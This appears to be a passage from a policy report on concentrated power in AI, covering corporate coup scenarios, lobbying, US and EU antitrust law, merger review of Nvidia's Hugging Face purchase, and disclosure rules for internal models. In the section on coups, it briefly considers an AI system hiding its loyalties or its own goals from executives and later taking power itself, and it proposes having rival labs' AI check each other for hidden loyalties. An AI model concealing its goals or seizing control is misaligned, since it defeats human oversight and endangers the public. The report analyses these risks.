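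The 18% covers more than the chance that a company will take over a country. The category's full name was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so it also included growing inequality and the centralization of power in governments. "Catastrophic" could mean the collapse of democracy around the world or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which isn't much more than Anthropic's $81 billion run rate. An expert who expected AI to make a few people very rich and many people somewhat poorer could reasonably have given a high number.

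The experts may also have been unusually worried. Many had volunteered, and they rated only the risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The ranking is better evidence than the percentages, because a tendency to worry would raise the estimates for all 24 risks. It shows that people who study AI risks consider concentrated power about as serious as cyberattacks, which get far more attention from governments.

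### Armies, rivals and disobedient AI

A government can arrest a chief executive, cut off a data centre's electricity or send soldiers to occupy it. The Trump administration has already chosen who may use some new models. The British East India Company, the most powerful company in history, ruled much of India in the early nineteenth century with an army of more than 200,000 men, but Parliament still took India away from it in 1858.

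Advocates of the coup theory reply that a state has less power over a company the more it depends on that company. If the army's weapons, communications and planning all ran on one developer's models, the government would hesitate to use the army against that developer. This argument holds only if governments buy everything from one supplier, and most have good reasons not to.

Their other reply is more convincing. When a government takes control of a company's AI, the power passes to whoever runs the government. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. So the existence of armies is a good reason to doubt that a company will rule a country, but a much weaker reason to expect power to stay widely shared.

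A company would also have trouble staying far enough ahead. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 soon disappeared, and someone trying to seize power with the second-best AI would have little chance. Forethought answers that a lead of a few months could be enormous once AI does the research, and that companies won't release their most dangerous abilities for others to use. That answer fails if AI doesn't speed up research much.

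Davidson thinks that even two separate laboratories would provide many of the benefits of competition, since an army could use both companies' systems and have each check the other for hidden loyalties. If a rival's AI controlled half of the army, a company couldn't count on a coup succeeding. A market with two strong developers may therefore be fairly safe from a corporate coup, even if it is bad for prices.

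Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised a different doubt. An AI system that can hide its loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding its own goals from the executive who thinks it is loyal. He questioned whether chief executives of AI companies, who have comfortable lives, would risk everything on a plan with, say, a one in twenty chance of putting an uncontrollable machine in charge.

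Davidson replied that the company might have better tests than outsiders do and might trust the results. It might also have already accepted much the same risk when it decided to sell the model. But he conceded that a plotter would want to get the company's AI into the armed forces ahead of rivals' AI, and that an executive who feared losing control of it would hesitate.

Fear that the AI would take power for itself could deter some executives from attempting a coup. But an executive who wrongly trusted the AI might go ahead, and Forethought thinks the coup could succeed for a while before the AI took over. Ordinary people would be no better off than if the AI had obeyed the executive.

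### Do coups distract from lobbying?

A critic could accept all of this and still think coups get too much attention. Companies already influence governments by lobbying, funding campaigns, hiring former officials and paying for research that favors them. Most of this is legal, and none of it requires superhuman AI.

*The Closing Window* (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against limits on advanced AI, as they already do against attempts at regulation. It argues that these companies' leaders tend to believe in the benefits of AI and stand to gain enormously from building it, so they may oppose limits even when the risks to everyone else are high. It also cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-written news site that tried to discredit the company's critics.

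AI could make lobbying much more effective. 80,000 Hours imagines a company studying every member of Congress individually and offering each one money and expert AI help with re-election. It adds that nobody knows how well this would work, because people may already be fairly good at resisting persuasion.

The critic is right that a company today is far more likely to weaken a bill than to overthrow a president, and the public can learn about much lobbying from official records. But lobbying can also lead to the larger danger. If a company persuades legislators to drop a requirement to disclose its internal models, outsiders lose one way to notice a dangerous concentration of power. Forethought points out that some political misuse of AI would look much like legal lobbying, so a rule aimed only at coups could easily miss it.

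Talking about coups may also do some harm. 80,000 Hours worries that if everyone thinks everyone else is trying to take control, some will try to do it first. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI's founders responded to their fear of a DeepMind dictatorship by seeking an overwhelming hardware advantage.

Any AI company can lobby, but a dominant one would face fewer informed critics. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, for example, criticised the leading developers' plan for a slowdown. He understood the technology and had a commercial reason to speak up. If every smaller AI company depended on a single leading developer for models, a senator would struggle to find a second opinion.

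## Which outside checks could stop a dominant developer?

Some checks on a dominant developer don't depend on its goodwill or its critics. Courts can punish it for abusing a monopoly, and competition authorities can stop it from buying other companies. Newer laws make AI developers report on models they use only internally. Customers and governments can protect themselves by keeping alternatives available.

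### Why American law rarely makes a company supply its rivals

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" a trade, but merely having a monopoly is legal. A plaintiff must prove that the company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept this power through something other than a better product, good management or luck.

No AI developer clearly has monopoly power today. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, citing a 1945 ruling against Alcoa, puts the floor for liability at a 65% market share, about twice Anthropic's estimated share of generative AI revenue. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* calls the market for general-purpose models an oligopoly of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Section 2 of the Sherman Act does little to restrain three companies that each treat their rivals badly without conspiring. It does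 cover attempts to monopolise, but only those with a dangerous probability of success.

Even a monopolist can usually choose its customers. The main exception comes from a dispute between ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado. One company owned three of the town's four mountains and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket to all four. In 1978 the larger company demanded a bigger share of the revenue, and ended the joint ticket when Highlands refused. It wouldn't sell Highlands lift tickets for its three mountains even at full retail price. Highlands' share of Aspen skiing fell from 20.5% in the 1976–77 season to 11% four years later. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands. A company that turns down full-price sales to a rival probably expects to profit later from the rival's weakness.

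The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *Verizon Communications, Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), usually called *Trinko*. A telecommunications law required Verizon to let competitors use its local telephone network, and a competitor's customer accused Verizon of deliberately giving them poor service. The Court rejected the antitrust claim. It placed the Aspen case "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2 and noted that nobody had accused Verizon of ending a voluntary arrangement. According to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Trinko Decision*, the majority emphasised that even monopolists have no general duty to deal with their rivals. The Court worried that companies would invest less if they had to share the results, that judges would have to set prices and terms, and that forced negotiations could encourage competitors to collude.

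Lawyers disagree about how much *Trinko* protects monopolists. Speaking for the Justice Department, Kades argued in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks* that the ruling is much less powerful than some companies and their lawyers claim. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026) cites a 2020 case in which an appeals court rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended claims of this kind.

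A rival might also rely on the "essential facility" doctrine, which goes back to a 1912 case about railways that controlled the terminals in St Louis. The U.S. Department of Justice explained in its *Trinko* brief that lower courts sometimes make an integrated monopolist share an input with companies that compete with it in a related market. According to Network Law Review's *Antidote 9*, the federal appeals court that covers San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, seems to accept both this exception and the Aspen one, but it still ruled for Apple, which had withheld data from a competitor. It is hard to call a model essential while other developers sell one nearly as good.

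The Aspen test for refusals to deal is whether a company gave up profit to hurt a rival. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022), a law review article, argues that this test conflicts with antitrust law's focus on whether the refusal excludes a competitor. The test would also miss a developer short of chips that cut off a rival, because it could sell the rival's capacity to other customers and give up no profit.

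### Would the law have reached Windsurf or Cursor?

Windsurf's situation looked a lot like Highlands'. Anthropic had sold to it willingly, Windsurf was ready to keep paying, and Anthropic openly said it didn't want to sell Claude to OpenAI. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a law paper, adds that Anthropic had a second incentive, because it sold its own coding agent. But Anthropic wasn't a monopolist, so a claim under section 2 would almost certainly have failed. Anthropic could also have pointed to its shortage of computing power.

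Cursor's case would have been weaker because it had about two and a half months' notice and about 5% of its traffic was at stake. OpenAI would have struggled to sue over losing access to Claude because Anthropic accused it of breaking the terms of service. Contract law would have helped little, since API agreements usually let the supplier end access without giving a reason, as Farella Braun + Martel note.

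If a developer with 80% of the market cut a coding tool's access to its models, as Anthropic did to Windsurf, the tool would have a serious antitrust case. A developer that never sold its best model to rivals would be much safer, because it would have no voluntary arrangement to end. American law therefore gives rivals a stronger case against a developer that sells an automated researcher and later withdraws it than against one that keeps it in-house from the start, though keeping it in-house could do more to extend the developer's lead.

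Courts are stricter about the conditions a company attaches to supplying a product than about a plain refusal to supply it. A dominant developer that supplied its models to coding tools only if they dropped competing models would be doing something close to what Google did with its default contracts.

### European law goes further

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Courts presume that a company with more than 50% of a market is dominant, and the European Commission sometimes finds dominance at around 40%. Unlike American monopolisation law, Article 102 also bans unfairly high prices.

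European courts traditionally required a rival to show that it couldn't do without the thing it was refused. In February 2025 the EU's top court relaxed this rule in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for car screens. Google had kept out an app for finding charging stations. The court held that if a company builds a platform for others to use, refusing access can be an abuse even when the excluded app could survive without it. AI developers build their APIs for other companies to use, so the ruling would help a start-up that lost access to one. The WhatsApp order rests on similar reasoning. But the start-up would first have to show that the developer was dominant, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly was during their disputes.

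The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts large platforms without requiring proof of abuse. The Commission designates platforms as "gatekeepers", normally those with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers in the EU, and they must then follow a list of rules. One rule bars gatekeepers from using their business customers' non-public data to compete with them. For a start-up that fears its AI supplier will read its prompts, this would be the most useful rule in either system. However, the Act applies only to listed services such as search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, and the original 2022 list doesn't include AI models. Even if the Commission designated a popular chatbot as a virtual assistant, the rules might not cover the same developer's API.

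Europe's rules on switching cloud providers offer even less protection. Since September 2025, customers have been able to leave with no more than two months' notice, and the provider has to help move their data. But as Constantin pointed out during the Cursor dispute, the rules don't help customers whose provider stops serving them. Customers who switch also can't take the model with them, so a company that has spent a year adjusting its prompts to Claude may have to rewrite many of them for another developer's model.

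### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Merger control can work before a rival is harmed. American authorities can ask a court to block a purchase if its effect *may be* to reduce competition substantially, so they need a convincing forecast of that effect but don't have to show that anyone has already been harmed.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing open-weight models and has more than 18 million users. Nvidia promised to keep the site open and not to require developers to use its chips, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026). Nvidia already sells most AI accelerators, and Hugging Face is an important source of the models that customers would turn to if a dominant developer cut them off.

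Nvidia probably has little reason to hide open models, because anyone who runs one needs chips. It would gain more by making these models work best on its own hardware. Bologa reports that ten civil society organisations raised this concern with European authorities, warning that Europe could replace its dependence on model makers with dependence on a chip maker.

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, adds that the department is also continuing an investigation of Nvidia's conduct that began under President Biden. 鲍's Chinese account of the same report, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, says officials also want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they bought its networking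 equipment. An investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and the department had not sued as of that report. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

The European Commission may not get to review the deal. It normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in annual sales in the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million, or roughly €130 million. A threshold based on sales can miss an important site that gives most things away.

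National authorities can sometimes refer a smaller deal to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024, when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides work among AI chips. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral*, Italy's competition authority can "call in" a deal below the usual thresholds if it sees concrete risks and the companies' combined worldwide sales reach €5 billion. Nvidia's sales alone exceed that figure, so Italy could probably call in the Hugging Face purchase too.

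The Commission approved the Run:ai deal without conditions, but Nvidia sued. Nvidia claims that the referral relied on "loosely defined" powers and violated legal certainty (*Nvidia v Commission*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). In March 2026, it told the judges that the Commission's approach affected all of its deals (Boyce, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*, 2026). The court plans to rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will probably lose its easiest way to review the Hugging Face deal. Even if Nvidia loses, a country would still have to request the review. Nine EU countries have call-in powers, but an Irish official said in June that nearly all of them except Italy had used theirs only once, according to MLex.

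A company can also avoid merger review by licensing another company's technology and hiring its leaders instead of buying it. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a competing chip designer, and hired its top executives. The Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid review. Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI was similar. Several EU countries asked the European Commission to review the Microsoft deal but withdrew their requests after a court limited such referrals, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*.

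Merger control also can't stop a developer from becoming dominant by automating its own research, because the authorities would have no deal to block.

### What developers must reveal about internal models

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) notes that AT&T, then a monopoly, held back the answering machine and the speakerphone because it feared they would hurt its existing business. An AI developer could likewise keep a model private while using it to build the next one, so governments have begun to ask about internal deployment.

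California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in September and December 2025, both mention internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these two laws with the EU's AI Act and a federal bill.

| Law | Does it cover internal models? | What must the developer report? | Does it protect whistleblowers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but it doesn't define "extensive" use | Quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 15 days | Yes, some employees |
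| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | Quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, but lawyers disagree | A detailed report when it sells a model; mostly a general safety framework before then | Yes, through a separate EU law |

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the laws. It is unclear which internal systems they cover. They rely on occasional assessments, although a company can change an internal model every day. And regulators depend on the developer to tell them that a system exists. Neither state has an independent way to check the summaries, which don't have to include the underlying test results. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

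Quarterly summaries could be too slow if AI took over AI research. In the earlier example, where the leader's progress triples, its lead in capability would have doubled by the time a regulator read the first summary.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside the company that built them. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it develops and uses only for scientific research. A developer could argue that this exemption covers an automated AI researcher. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) examines the arguments on both sides and calls it an open question. The exemption seems a poor fit for a model that also writes the company's commercial software, but no court has confirmed this.

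These laws target catastrophes rather than market power. A developer could describe its safety tests honestly without mentioning that it was using the model to widen its lead over every competitor. The reports would still help if they revealed a very capable internal model, because competition authorities could then ask their own questions.

### Whistleblowers and the bills in Congress

Employees may know about an internal model months before a regulator does. SB 53 forbids large developers to punish employees who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage major safety risks. An engineer who learned that a product team was reading a competitor's prompts would have to rely on more general laws. A 2020 federal law protects people who report price-fixing and other criminal cartels, but not those who report monopolisation.

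Several bills in Congress would give the federal government a bigger role. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would let officials demand a company's code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that officials could enforce the act only against models a company releases, and would need to know whom to ask.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three newer proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast models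 improve.

Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act would do the most to check a developer that kept its best model private, because evaluators inside the company could see the model. A rule about releases wouldn't cover a model that was never released. But none of the bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force.

### Alternatives that the developer can't withdraw

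**Open-weight models** protect customers without a lawsuit, because a developer cannot cut off a copy they have already downloaded. Ossowski (2026) explains in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* that governments can adapt open models to sensitive data and run them on their own computers. To do this, they would need much more technical expertise than most agencies have.

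The drawback is that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Users can remove its safeguards with a little extra training, and its maker can't see what they do with it. By contrast, when Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, it could limit access for two months while defenders repaired their software.

The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months. If the lag is six months, defenders have six months to fix the flaws a new closed model can find before everyone has a similar tool. But a start-up that switches to the open model also falls six months behind. Governments could reasonably encourage open release but make exceptions for models with the most dangerous abilities, though those exceptions would weaken open models as a check on a dominant developer where its lead mattered most.

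**Public computing capacity** would let researchers and small companies train or test models without renting from a competitor. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, and the EU has announced €20 billion for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That sum is about 3% of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to spend. Public clusters of this size won't produce a lasting rival to the leading developers, and much of the money will go to Nvidia.

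Marciniak argues that universities need enough computing power to test AI companies' claims without depending on those companies. Providing it for this purpose could be worth the expense. Examining a model takes far less computing than training one, though the developer would still have to give researchers access.

**Buying from several suppliers** gives competitors steady income and lets the buyer switch if it needs to. In the early 1980s, IBM wanted a second source for the Intel chips in its personal computers, so Intel licensed its designs to AMD. AMD is now one of Nvidia's main competitors in AI chips. The Pentagon took a similar approach in 2025 when it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

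Using a second supplier costs more. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on AI and moves 30% of the work to another developer that charges 10% more. It pays an extra $3 million, plus perhaps $5 million to connect and secure the second system. If losing its only supplier would cost it $500 million, the extra $8 million is worth paying when the chance of that loss is above 1.6% a year.

The suppliers also have to be independent. Anthropic rents computers from both Google and SpaceX, so an agency that buys Claude, Gemini and Grok doesn't have three fully independent suppliers. Corrigan warns of a related problem, a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same weaknesses.

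### Which checks would act in time?

Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice. Most legal checks take far longer, and some take longer than an AI company's lead is likely to last.

| Check | How long it has taken | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| American monopolisation case (Google search) | 4 years 10 months to a decision on remedies; appeals continue after six years | After the harm |
| European dominance case (Intel) | 15 years from the fine until a court finally quashed it | After the harm |
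| European interim order (WhatsApp) | Almost 8 months | During the harm |
| American temporary order (Epic v. Apple) | 11 days | During the harm |
| Merger review (Nvidia and Run:ai) | 5 weeks from notification to approval | Before the harm |
| Reports on internal models | 3 days to 3 months | May give a warning |
| Second supplier or open-weight model | Hours to weeks, if the customer has prepared | Before the harm |

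The Intel case shows that a long case can end badly for the authorities. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for how it had treated a competitor, AMD. Judges upheld the decision, then reconsidered it and annulled most of it, and the EU's top court confirmed in 2024 that Intel didn't have to pay, according to Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end*. A dispute over a smaller fine continued afterward.

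Courts can act quickly. In August 2020 the games company Epic sued Apple, which was about to cut off Epic's access to the tools it used to develop Unreal Engine, software that many other companies use to make games. Eleven days later a judge temporarily barred Apple from doing so. She didn't order Apple to restore Epic's own game, Fortnite, to the App Store, because Epic had broken its contract. A start-up cut off by a dominant developer could ask for a similar order, but it would have to persuade the judge that it might well win the case, which *Trinko* makes difficult.

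Checks that act early rely on forecasts, so an authority may block a harmless merger or approve a harmful one. Britain's regulator, for example, took about six weeks to reverse its view on whether Microsoft would gain by withholding Call of Duty. A monopoly case, by contrast, takes years partly because the court waits for evidence of what happened.

A developer that pulled ahead through internal research could avoid most of these checks, because it wouldn't be buying companies or ending contracts. Rivals couldn't distil a model it didn't sell, so open-weight models would fall further behind. Only the rules on internal deployment would be likely to reveal what was happening early enough, and the states that have them currently can't verify what the company reports or order it to slow down. By contrast, a developer that bought up its rivals or cut off a well-known coding tool would do so in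 public, and several authorities could respond.

### Who checks the government?

A government that can stop an AI company can also use that power for its own ends. This happened with antitrust law in 1971, when a White House tape recorded President Nixon telling an aide to keep the threat of lawsuits against the television networks if it would influence their programming more than suing would. An administration could similarly ask an AI company for a chatbot that favours it, or for access to customers' conversations, in return for approving a merger or a new model.

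President Trump's administration has already chosen which companies could use some new models. In the Hugging Face case, the Justice Department said it would keep prioritizing advances in "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. That goal could conflict with the department's enforcement role, since it may have to sue the industry's most valuable company. Trump has also held Nvidia shares, though 鲍 reports no sign that he is directly involved in the investigation.

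The risk that a check will be abused depends on how much discretion it gives to one official. A court that orders a developer to supply its rivals has to hear both sides and publish its reasons, and the developer can appeal. An official who can secretly block a model, or decide who gets to use it, could abuse that power far more easily. If Congress creates a regulator with that power, it could require written reasons and quick court review, and bar the agency's evaluators from sharing what they learn with the military or the police. State and foreign authorities would also make it harder for one president to protect a favoured company.

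Open-weight models and second suppliers give an official much less to bargain with. No president can recall every copy of a model that people have already downloaded, and a company that can buy from three developers doesn't need permission to use one of them. Public computing leaves officials more leverage, because whoever runs the machines decides who may use them.
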